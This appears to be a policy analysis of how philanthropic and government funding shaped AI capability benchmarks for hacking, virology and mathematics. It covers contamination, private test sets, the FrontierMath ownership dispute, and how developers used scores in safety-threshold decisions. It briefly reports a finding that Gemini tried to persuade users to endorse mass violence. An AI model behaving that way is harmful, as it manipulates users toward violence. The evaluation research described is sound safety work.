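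Researchers who work on evaluation methods also need benchmarks to study. Measuring how much an agent's hacking improves with better tools requires hacking tasks, and some problems become visible only after a benchmark exists. Statisticians could have predicted that CVE-Bench's 40 flaws would be too few to show how much a description of the flaw helps an attacking agent, but the results made the problem hard to ignore.

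Catherine Brewer and Alex Lawsen, who drafted the 2025 call, gave methods much more weight, though they also asked for harder benchmarks. In Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, they cited research showing that models are highly sensitive to changes in prompt format that don't affect meaning. They also cited *State of What Art?*, which found evaluations based on a single prompt unreliable and proposed using several. Stronger arguments for better methods came from *We need a Science of Evals*, *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, which argued for rigorous benchmarks designed around particular uses, and *AI Agents That Matter*, which argued that agent benchmarks needed major improvements in test design, standardization and cost tracking, all of which they cited.

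Cost matters in the example of the two agents because ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one. If agent A needs $500 of computing to solve a task that agent B solves for $20, a table of scores won't show a difference that would matter to most attackers.

Fast saturation is an argument for funding better methods and also for funding new benchmarks. A funder that pays for a two-year benchmark project may receive a test that the best models can already pass, while a good way of reporting attempts and calculating margins of error can be used with every later benchmark. However, no statistical method can fix a test on which every model scores 95%, so someone has to write harder tasks. Findings about methods also go out of date. An evaluator who had concluded from tests of GPT-4 that better scaffolding made little difference would have underestimated o1-preview.

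Cotra's order was probably right for 2023, when hardly any relevant tasks existed. It was harder to defend by early 2025, when Open Philanthropy had paid for more than a dozen benchmarks, each with its own rules on attempts, tools and partial credit. The value of all of them depended on questions that very few grants addressed. Paying for one reporting standard would hardly have reduced the number of benchmarks, so the funders could have started the benchmarks and the standard at the same time.

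### Later money for comparable results

Other funders have since paid much smaller amounts for shared infrastructure. The US National Science Foundation awarded Lehigh University $320,000 for a project led by Lichao Sun that ran from August 2025 to July 2026, according to a copy of the award record in AI Analytics' *POSE*. The project aims to replace fragmented methods for testing whether language models are trustworthy with a common open-source system.

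Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, funded a more general solution in the first half of 2026. It gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. The coalition had called the state of evaluations flawed and said that researchers did not agree on how to document what an evaluation is good for. It built a standard format for recording results so that people can compare them across models and companies. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, has adopted the format.

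The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard of results in that format. Sammy Martin explained in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that results were scattered across system cards, papers and leaderboards, and that the same model could get different scores on the same benchmark because nobody had recorded the testing conditions. The two imaginary agents illustrate this problem, and a year earlier the staff member had hoped a reporting standard would address it.

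The average Open Philanthropy benchmark grant was about 18 times the size of the EvalEval grant. Founders Pledge also spent most of its own evaluation money on new tests. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to evaluate whether models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed these evaluations before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That deadline is a good reason to fund new tests, and FAR.AI had shown that a new test can have quick effects. It had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

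A small grant may be enough for this work, because the coalition already had its members and format, and a dashboard costs much less than paying virologists or security experts to write tasks. The people who run the tests bear the larger expense, because Eval Cards can display only the conditions they recorded. If a developer reported a score years ago without the number of attempts, somebody would have to rerun the test to make the score comparable, and the original model may no longer be available.

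## Private test sets and restricted release

There are two reasons to withhold a test. The first is contamination. If a model saw the questions during training, its score can mislead even when the test conditions are well documented. The second is that the questions or answers might help an attacker. The two reasons call for keeping the test from different people.

| | Contamination | Hazardous content |
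|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The score overstates the model's skill | An attacker learns something useful |
| Who should not have the test | People who train models, and anyone who might publish it | Anyone who might misuse it |
| Who can have it | Regulators and academics | Regulators, vetted academics and developers' safety staff |
| When secrecy can end | When researchers retire the test | Perhaps never |

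A developer's safety staff need tests of dangerous skills more than almost anyone, but they work for the company that trains the model. Giving them a virology test is unlikely to lead to an attack, though the questions could end up in training data.

### How a private set reveals contamination

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial developers often do not disclose what they trained on, and the data may cover much of the internet. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes the same problem with many openly released models, some of which build on other models whose training data is also undisclosed. Even a full search for a question's exact text could miss a translation or a reworded copy.

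Researchers can also probe a model for signs of memorization, for example by hiding part of a question and asking the model to fill it in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls these methods noisy and contested. A private set allows a simpler check. Suppose researchers have written 1,000 questions:

1. They pick 200 at random to keep private and publish the other 800.
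2. They test an old model that finished training before publication. It scores 40% on both parts, so the two parts are about equally difficult.
3. A year later they test a new model. It scores 60% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones.

The margin of error on the 15-point gap is about

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 800 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08,

or eight points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The new model has improved, but by about five points rather than 20. The researchers can also estimate how much it memorized. If it could solve 45% of the questions by itself and had memorized the answers to a share *c* of the public ones, its public score would be 0.45 + 0.55*c*. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives a *c* of about 0.27, or roughly 220 of the 800 questions.

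Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions is a useful check only if the private questions stay private. If they leak too, both scores rise and the gap between them disappears. Running the test can itself cause a leak, because a tester who uses a company's API sends every question to that company's servers. Some companies offer not to keep the data, which helps if the tester trusts them.

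If a whole benchmark is already public, researchers can write a new one to match it. GSM1k does this for a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new version. The survey also warns about agents that find published answers on the web during a test. Keeping the questions unpublished protects against this, but relying on training dates does not, because an old model can search the web as easily as a new one.

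### What the funders asked for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the strictest request: its 2025 call required a comparison of scores on public and private test sets. It also offered to fund uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, modeled on GSM1k, and separately asked for guidance on handling test sets that might be dangerous or classified.

In its announcement, Anthropic asked for tests that models had not seen in training, but it did not require builders to withhold any questions from the company. A builder could have offered to keep back a fifth of them, for example. Once Anthropic owned a test, only its internal rules could keep engineers from training on it or checking their progress against it.

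The UK AI Safety Institute had an advantage as the buyer in its bounty because it did not train frontier models. It referred applicants to a separate document for the ownership terms and kept the accepted evaluations in its private repository. This protects against contamination as long as the institute tests models carefully, but it also means that only the institute can find mistakes in the tasks.

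The AI Safety Fund's preference for open release makes contamination harder to detect, because a benchmark builder who publishes everything by default has no private test set to compare public scores against.

### Who can get the biology tests

When FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, its set of biology research questions, it published 80% of the dataset and kept 20% private to monitor contamination (Rodriques, 2024). If the announced total of 2,457 questions covers both parts, about 490 are private. For a model that gets half the questions right, a set of that size can reveal a gap as small as about five percentage points between the public and private scores.

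The private portion of LAB-Bench is much less useful for the individual categories. The benchmark has 41 cloning scenarios, which FutureHouse considered the best sign of a useful assistant. The private fifth is about eight questions, so one lucky answer changes the private cloning score by about 12 points. The launch announcement did not give separate scores for the public and private parts.

FutureHouse decides who can use the private questions. UK AISI's open collection of tests includes a version of LAB-Bench built on the public data, which Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* describes as slightly smaller than the full set. Scores from this version are therefore based on slightly different questions from FutureHouse's original results.

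*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks and software to run them. It includes reworded versions of some of LAB-Bench's literature questions. LAB-Bench had been public for almost two years, so models may have learned from the original questions. The DNA and protein sequence tasks are easier to renew. A biologist wrote 20 kinds of question, and the team made 20 variants of each with different sequences. Researchers who suspected contamination could produce another 20 of each for little money.

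The Virology Capabilities Test dataset is available only to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on AI and biological safety, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Forum did not explain who decides whether an applicant qualifies, or what happens if they don't. There appears to be no public case of an academic being turned away. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because neither the Forum nor SecureBio, which built the test, seems to publish the number of requests, and rejected applicants have little reason to complain in public.

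SecureBio's handling of another dataset suggests how such a system might work. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, share a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test methods of removing knowledge from models. Their form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, requires applicants to list their affiliations and every collaborator who might see the papers, and to promise not to pass them on. It includes an instruction to send an email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours. Checks that fast probably can't be very thorough, but the form creates a record of who has the data.

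The bacterial benchmark took longer to reach users because the Forum's hazard review was still under way in June 2025. The Forum did not name the reviewers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) described a trial of the dataset that December but did not state who could obtain it.

Ackerman and colleagues prepared three versions of the benchmark: one that names bacteria and places, one that leaves out the bacteria, and one that leaves out both, which users complete themselves. None comes with an answer key. They argued that this reduces the hazard and also prevents training on the benchmark, because the correct answers aren't online. The first claim is sound, but the second is too strong, since a developer who has the prompts can write its own answers or train the model to refuse them. They also suggested using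 the 124 prompts that drew the riskiest responses as a priority set for further training. Contamination can make a model look less dangerous as well as more skilled. A model that had learned to refuse those prompts would look safer on the benchmark, but it would have to be tested on unseen prompts to find out whether it was safer in general.

### The FrontierMath dispute

People disagreed about whom the FrontierMath benchmark was private from. OpenAI commissioned it from Epoch AI, and none of the four programs paid to create it. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 for improvements, in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

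Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that started the dispute, claimed that most of them expected the questions to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its 25% score on the benchmark, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI had the problems. Fortune covered the criticism on 21 January 2025 in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

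Epoch AI then reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

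Epoch AI's agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them and did not name the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

The 50 withheld problems did not help anyone assess o3's score at the time, because Epoch AI was still finishing the set in January. Its lead mathematician believed that OpenAI's result was genuine but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Even the completed set could expose large-scale memorization but not a modest amount, because the margin of error on 50 problems is 12 points for a model that solves a quarter of them. Since OpenAI would see the problems, it could also in principle hire mathematicians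 to solve them.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on FrontierMath, and one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, denied that the company had used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Some critics wanted a written agreement. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written agreement would be very reassuring, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and people often don't notice that they are training on test data.

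Other critics raised an objection that applies even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. A company with its own copy of the test can run it on dozens of small experimental models and continue with the design that scores best, while a company that has to send each finished model to Epoch AI gets one score at the end. Some contributors may have thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities, but on this view they had also given OpenAI a research tool that its rivals lacked. One commenter, after hearing the concern explained, still thought that the benefit of informing the world outweighed the acceleration of AI development. Another asked why the data mattered when companies already had a vast number of hard problems to train on. The best answer was that difficult, high-quality tests are much scarcer than difficult training problems.

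Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part in future projects, and to disclose both to the public. It has largely done so for FrontierMath, whose page now discloses that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset. The ownership did not change, because Epoch AI had already sold the problems. One commenter estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, about the range of Open Philanthropy's larger benchmark grants. A philanthropic funder could have afforded to keep it independent, although Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI.

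Anthropic's initiative could have produced many instances of the same arrangement, in which a developer owns a test that its rivals and the public cannot see. The public learned the FrontierMath terms because people objected to them, but without a list of Anthropic's grantees, outsiders do not know whom to ask.

### Errors in a private benchmark

FrontierMath also shows how long mistakes can last in a test that few people can read. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human review, and the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

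By then the benchmark was 19 months old. Companies had advertised their scores on it, and Open Philanthropy had cited o3's gains as a reason to demand harder tests. When an official answer is wrong, correct solutions are marked as failures, so errors of this kind usually make models look weaker than they are. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post and not a strong source, reports that scores rose on the corrected version while the rankings stayed broadly the same. The errors would therefore have mattered little to someone choosing between two models, but they could have led to a serious mistake in deciding whether a model had crossed a safety threshold, which depends on the score itself.

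Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so few readers could have checked many of them, and the models of 2024 would have been little help. But only twelve problems are public even now, so almost nobody outside Epoch AI could check them. If the problems had been public, a mathematician who disagreed with an answer could have reported it within days. Epoch AI deserves credit for looking for the errors itself and publishing an embarrassing number.

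Even fewer people can read the hazardous biology tests. Virologists scored low on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its official answers are worth checking, but only approved users can do so. The bacterial benchmark has no official answers, so mistakes would come from the 15 experts who graded the responses. Other researchers cannot repeat that trial because Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name. The model had refused only about 8% of the prompts, and they feared that naming it would show attackers which model to use. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the risk rating.

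Evaluation results, like test questions, can raise concerns about hazards. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum warned that reporting on biological evaluations might draw attention to ways of misusing AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure, based on discussions among experts from the Forum's member companies. Some tiering is sensible, since publishing a list of effective prompts is very different from publishing a score. But the companies would benefit commercially if an alarming score fell into a restricted tier, so they are poorly placed to decide alone what to restrict.

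### Ways to share a test without publishing it

Vetted access is the most practical answer to these objections because it lets independent experts check the questions and repeat the results without making the questions public. Its value depends on details the Forum has left out, such as who approves applications, on what grounds, how quickly, and whether critics of the funders have the same chance of approval as the funders' partners. Publishing an annual count of requests and refusals would reveal nothing hazardous.

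With third-party hosting, an independent organization keeps the test and runs it on everyone's models. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, so outside readers can compare models under equal conditions without seeing the problems. A host can still make mistakes, as the 2026 correction showed, or have a funder with special privileges. It also has to send its questions to the model. The double-blind methods OpenMined has tried would solve this last problem, but they are not yet routine for the largest models.

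Researchers can also publish part of a hazardous test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) covers only biology that its builders, advised by outside experts, thought safe to disclose, and anyone can download it. Nemesys Insights objected to tests that avoid the most dangerous bacteria, because a model may know more or less about those bacteria than about harmless substitutes. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, lets researchers redact sensitive prompts and responses while keeping the labels and identifiers for each item, so that others can reproduce the statistics. Critics can check the statistics from redacted data, but not whether an expert graded a response correctly. Nemesys's experts had to see the complete responses to grade them.

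Mathematics now has an alternative to tests with secret answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. While the problems were open, there was no answer key to leak or get wrong. The test becomes less useful as solutions are published, because they can enter the training data of later models. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems at once.

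A computer can check some biology answers, such as the designed DNA sequences in LABBench2, but it cannot check advice on why a virus failed to grow. For questions like that, somebody has to write down the right answer and decide who may read it.

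## How developers and governments used the funded benchmarks

Developers and governments have used the funded benchmarks in three main ways. A developer may report a model's score in its system card, the document it publishes with the model. A government institute or an independent tester may run the benchmark on a model before its release. A developer may also use the score as evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework.

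Benchmarks matter most when developers use them to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in a safety framework, because the framework can then require them to add safeguards. A score in a system card creates no such requirement and may even work as advertising. Government tests give results to people who do not sell the model, but the US and British institutes that ran them in 2024 could not block a release.

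A developer can also list a benchmark next to a threshold without giving it much weight. One way to judge the benchmark's influence is to ask whether the company would have decided differently with a much higher or lower score.

### Cybench, from 17.5% to 100%

Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford developed *Cybench* (2024) with funding from Open Philanthropy and wanted governments to use it. They published its hacking tasks and code because the capture-the-flag challenges that UK AISI and OpenAI had already used to test models were not open source, so others could not easily run them. They also argued that governments lacked systematic information about what hacking agents could do.

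The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran Cybench on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the model solved 32.5% of the 40 tasks in at least one of ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In the same joint test, UK AISI instead used 47 hacking tasks of its own choosing, 32 of them private.

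The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks (45%). It solved every task that any of the comparison models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. But no model solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

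These scores depended heavily on the test conditions. The Stanford team gave each model one attempt of up to 15 steps, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5%. US AISI allowed up to 100 messages, and the same model averaged 26.2% with one attempt and reached 32.5% with ten. The change in conditions raised the model's score by up to 15 points, more than the 12.5-point gap between it and o1 when US AISI tested both the same way.

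The two halves of the joint test also ranked the models differently. On Cybench, o1 beat the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 45% to 35%. On UK AISI's easier tasks, which a technical person without security training should be able to do, Claude beat o1 by 90% to 79%. There were few tasks, and UK AISI considered o1's results within the margin of error of the best existing models. The results suggest that the two models were roughly comparable at hacking.

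Both institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release. They shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release, so the companies could have acted on them, but there is no public evidence that either did.

Scores rose quickly over the next 14 months. The figures for 2025 models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results relevant to an AI takeover. Anthropic ran the later tests itself.

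| Model | Released | Cybench score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | Stanford, one attempt |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 32.5% | US AISI, best of ten attempts |
| o1 | December 2024 | 45% | US AISI, best of ten attempts |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | TakeOverBench's collected scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | TakeOverBench's collected scores |
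| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | Anthropic, average over 30 attempts per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | Anthropic, average over 30 attempts per task |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | Anthropic, average over 10 attempts per task |

The different conditions probably caused the apparent drop between o1 and Opus 4 and part of the jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic also used only 35 of the 40 tasks, according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus.

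Cybench stopped distinguishing between Anthropic's best models in February 2026, 18 months after Stanford published it. AI World reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described the benchmark as saturated, and kenhuangus writes that in April Anthropic called it "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities." Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both had perfect scores on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a harder test in which models reproduce flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

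A perfect score on Cybench may also overstate a model's skill. The tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and the organizers published detailed solutions. Most of the models the team tested in 2024 had finished training before nearly half the tasks came out, but the models of 2026 could have trained on all of them. Cybench has no private tasks for comparison. Some of the improvement is real, because models also did much better on private tests. The Decoder reports that every leading model has fully solved UK AISI's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 100% on Cybench.

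Anthropic does not appear to have used Cybench to decide whether a model had crossed a safety threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 places Cybench in the same chapter as the biology tests for ASL-4, but the Responsible Scaling Policy of that time treated hacking as a capability to watch and set no formal threshold for it. No Cybench score would therefore have formally required a higher safety level, though the company could still choose to add safeguards.

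Saturation has clearer consequences where a threshold exists. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests could "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy," as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk report. Once every new model passes, the company needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

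Harder hacking tests have since replaced Cybench. According to Anthropic's summary, its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and a test of attacks on the Firefox browser. These tests still leave room for improvement. In a comparison that R&D World published in 2026, Mythos Preview produced the intended exploit in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 120.

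### LAB-Bench

US AISI gave the same two models 1,166 questions from five of LAB-Bench's eight categories. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. It roughly matched them on tables, and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it could write and run Python code with biology software. This access significantly improved its sequence answers but had no clear effect on cloning. UK AISI ran its own biology tests and kept the findings private.

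Whether a model beats human experts depends partly on the scoring. The biologists could skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the biologists the score that random guessing would have earned on the questions they skipped. For example, a biologist who answered 70 of 100 four-option questions and got 60 right would gain 7.5 points for the 30 skipped questions, for a score of 67.5%. A model that scored 65% would beat this biologist without the adjustment but not with it.

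US AISI thought multiple-choice tests were most useful for revealing large gaps between models and trained experts. When a model reached expert level, testers would need other evidence, such as a trial in which people do laboratory tasks with the model's help.

By the end of 2024, less than six months after FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, models had matched the experts on tables and sequences, but cloning remained difficult. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, cited the table and sequence categories as evidence that the benchmark was close to saturation.

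Developers then kept using the parts of the benchmarks that still suited them. OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" among its biological risk tests. This version of LAB-Bench's protocol questions drops the multiple-choice answers, which makes the questions harder because a model can no longer find the right answer by eliminating the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes LAB-Bench's figure questions among its general tests of image understanding, where a high score is a selling point and has no bearing on a safety threshold.

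LABBench2, FutureHouse's successor to LAB-Bench, may restore some of the benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. But Anthropic included neither version in the automated tests it used to assess Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Mythos 5 (June 2026) against its biological weapons thresholds.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Of the funded benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test has come closest to influencing a safety decision. Anthropic uses it to assess its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with existing chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold, CB-2, concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treats a score at or above the virologists' average of 22.1% as notable.

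Every leading model that Anthropic compared cleared this mark easily:

| Model | Score on the virology test |
|---|---|
| Human virologists | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |

No model in the table scores near 100%, so the test can still measure substantial improvement. It can also distinguish models whose scores are far enough apart. If Anthropic ran all 322 questions, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would be slightly larger than the margin of error of about eight points, while the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview would be much too small to be meaningful.

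The pass mark is less useful than the scale. OpenAI's o3 had already scored about twice the pass mark when the test came out, so the mark was already obsolete for the best models. A higher mark might help, but someone would have to explain why, for example, a score of 70% corresponds to greater danger than 50%.

Anthropic gave the virology result limited weight when it classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 and applied ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, to its companion model, Fable 5. It considered the automated tests "some support" for this decision and one indicator among several. Without compelling evidence to the contrary, Anthropic would have reached the same classification based on experts' attempts to obtain dangerous help, a planning exercise and the model's general strength compared with earlier models. A slightly lower virology score would therefore almost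 certainly not have changed the decision. A score below the virologists' average might have prompted questions, but Anthropic had other evidence that the model was capable.

The decision about CB-2 was much closer. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was near the threshold but concluded that it had not crossed it. Anthropic's strongest evidence of dangerous ability included a two-day exercise in which pairs of people with general biology PhDs, working with the model, did better overall than specialists in the relevant field. Expert graders estimated that the teams' output would normally take 40 to 95 working days to produce. Anthropic also relied on expert assessments and a test of how well the model could predict which modified viral shells would assemble correctly. Its strongest evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold was that the model rarely proposed novel approaches and often continued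 with plans after noticing flaws in them.

None of the funded benchmarks were part of this reasoning. Virology test scores contributed a little to a decision that was already fairly clear, and the people making the difficult decision used other evidence.

SecureBio has built successors to the virology test, including the Human Pathology Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. It ran all three on a pre-release version of a new model, which set a record on the virology test. SecureBio reports that on the two newer tests, even after a correction for refusals, the model outperformed all others except Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have seriously underestimated what those two models knew, so comparisons between developers now depend on how testers treat refusals or whether they can get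 versions without safeguards.

### Use across developers

The table below compares five funded benchmarks by who used them and what the users concluded. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI and outside testers, but not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, whose choices may differ.

| Benchmark and funder | Outside testing before release | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Open Philanthropy | US AISI, 2024. Compared models, with no verdict on safety | Reported in 2025 and 2026. Concluded by April 2026 that it was no longer informative | Runs other capture-the-flag challenges |
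| LAB-Bench, Open Philanthropy | US AISI, 2024. Compared models with biologists, with no verdict on safety | Reported the figure questions in 2026 as a general image test | Open-ended protocol questions in its 2026 biological risk assessment |
| Virology Capabilities Test, AI Safety Fund | SecureBio. Ranked a pre-release model above all others it had tested | Some support in 2026 for classifying Mythos 5 as CB-1 | Multimodal virology questions in its 2026 biological risk assessment |
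| CVE-Bench, Open Philanthropy | None in the US and UK tests of 2024, which came before it | Not among the tests highlighted in September 2026 | Part of its 2026 cybersecurity assessment |
| Bacterial benchmark, AI Safety Fund | No published use | Not among the automated tests for Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 | Not among the tests for GPT-5.5 Instant |

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 critical web application flaws, is the clearest case of a company using a hacking benchmark from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call in its threshold assessment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant includes it in the assessment under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, along with a set of capture-the-flag challenges and a "cyber range," a simulated network that a model attacks. Its inclusion shows that OpenAI considered the results relevant, but not how much the CVE-Bench score alone would have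 affected the company's decision.

### Why some benchmarks went unused

Testers may have used a benchmark even if it doesn't appear in a system card. Coefficient Giving mentions that testers have used some of its other funded tasks privately, without naming them. Still, the benchmarks with a public record of use have a lot in common, and how they differ from the rest suggests several reasons why developers don't use some tests.

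The cost of running a test can limit how often developers use it. US AISI ran five models on Cybench ten times per task, for a total of 2,000 attempts, and a program could mark each one by checking for the flag. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call allowed tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per run. At $1,000 a run, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $200,000 per model, excluding human graders. A developer could afford that for an important release, but it would be hard to justify for each intermediate version of a model. Testing time is also short, and US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that longer access would have made their conclusions more robust.

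Public tests also take work to adopt. US AISI had to rewrite parts of Cybench so it would run in UK AISI's Inspect software and fix bugs in some of the challenges, which it could do because the code was open. The bacterial benchmark has no answer key, so a developer that wanted to repeat the original trial would need to recruit experts to grade the answers.

Easy benchmarks saturate, as Cybench did, and benchmarks whose tasks fall short of the relevant danger cannot settle the question posed in a company's framework. Coefficient Giving described Cybench as measuring a precursor to catastrophic hacking skills, and LAB-Bench has a similar limitation. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Automated tests that remain in use can still play a small part in a decision, as the virology test did.

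The Frontier Model Forum's hazard review held back the bacterial benchmark during 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic had automated biology tests that it had used on several models and wanted to keep unchanged so that scores remained comparable. A new test has to be considerably better than an established one to justify losing that comparability.

The most important reason is probably that developers and governments could build or buy tests to fit their own needs. Anthropic worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science on long virology tasks, in which a model has to design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied an RNA sequence design test it had already given to 57 people recruited from the top of the American job market in biology and machine learning. Because the sequences are unpublished, Anthropic could be confident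 that its models had not seen them, something it could not be with a public benchmark.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023, including simulated multi-step attacks, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its expert-level tasks still separated the leading models in 2026, when GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind has its own capture-the-flag challenges and Meta has CyberSecEval, which TakeOverBench described as an equally valid alternative to Cybench if recent results became available.

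### What the funding caused

Use of a funded benchmark doesn't prove that the funding made a difference. The researchers might have built the benchmark anyway, someone else might have built a similar one, or its users might have made the same decision without it.

The Stanford team had presumably built most of Cybench before the official date of its grant, though it may have known that the money was coming. Two other hacking benchmarks already existed. InterCode-CTF used tasks aimed at high school students, which took its authors an average of three and a half minutes to solve, and the NYU CTF Dataset used tasks from a competition for university students. Without Cybench, US AISI could have used either, as UK AISI did with 15 tasks from the same university competition.

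Those substitutes would have been worse because they covered a narrower range of difficulty. The Stanford team judged a task with the highest difficulty rating in the university set to be comparable to a Cybench task that took the fastest human team 45 minutes. Cybench contains much harder tasks and rates all of them by how long people needed. A benchmark without the harder tasks would probably have saturated months earlier. The grant therefore plausibly provided a wider range of difficulty and a clear comparison with human teams, even if hacking tests would have existed without it.

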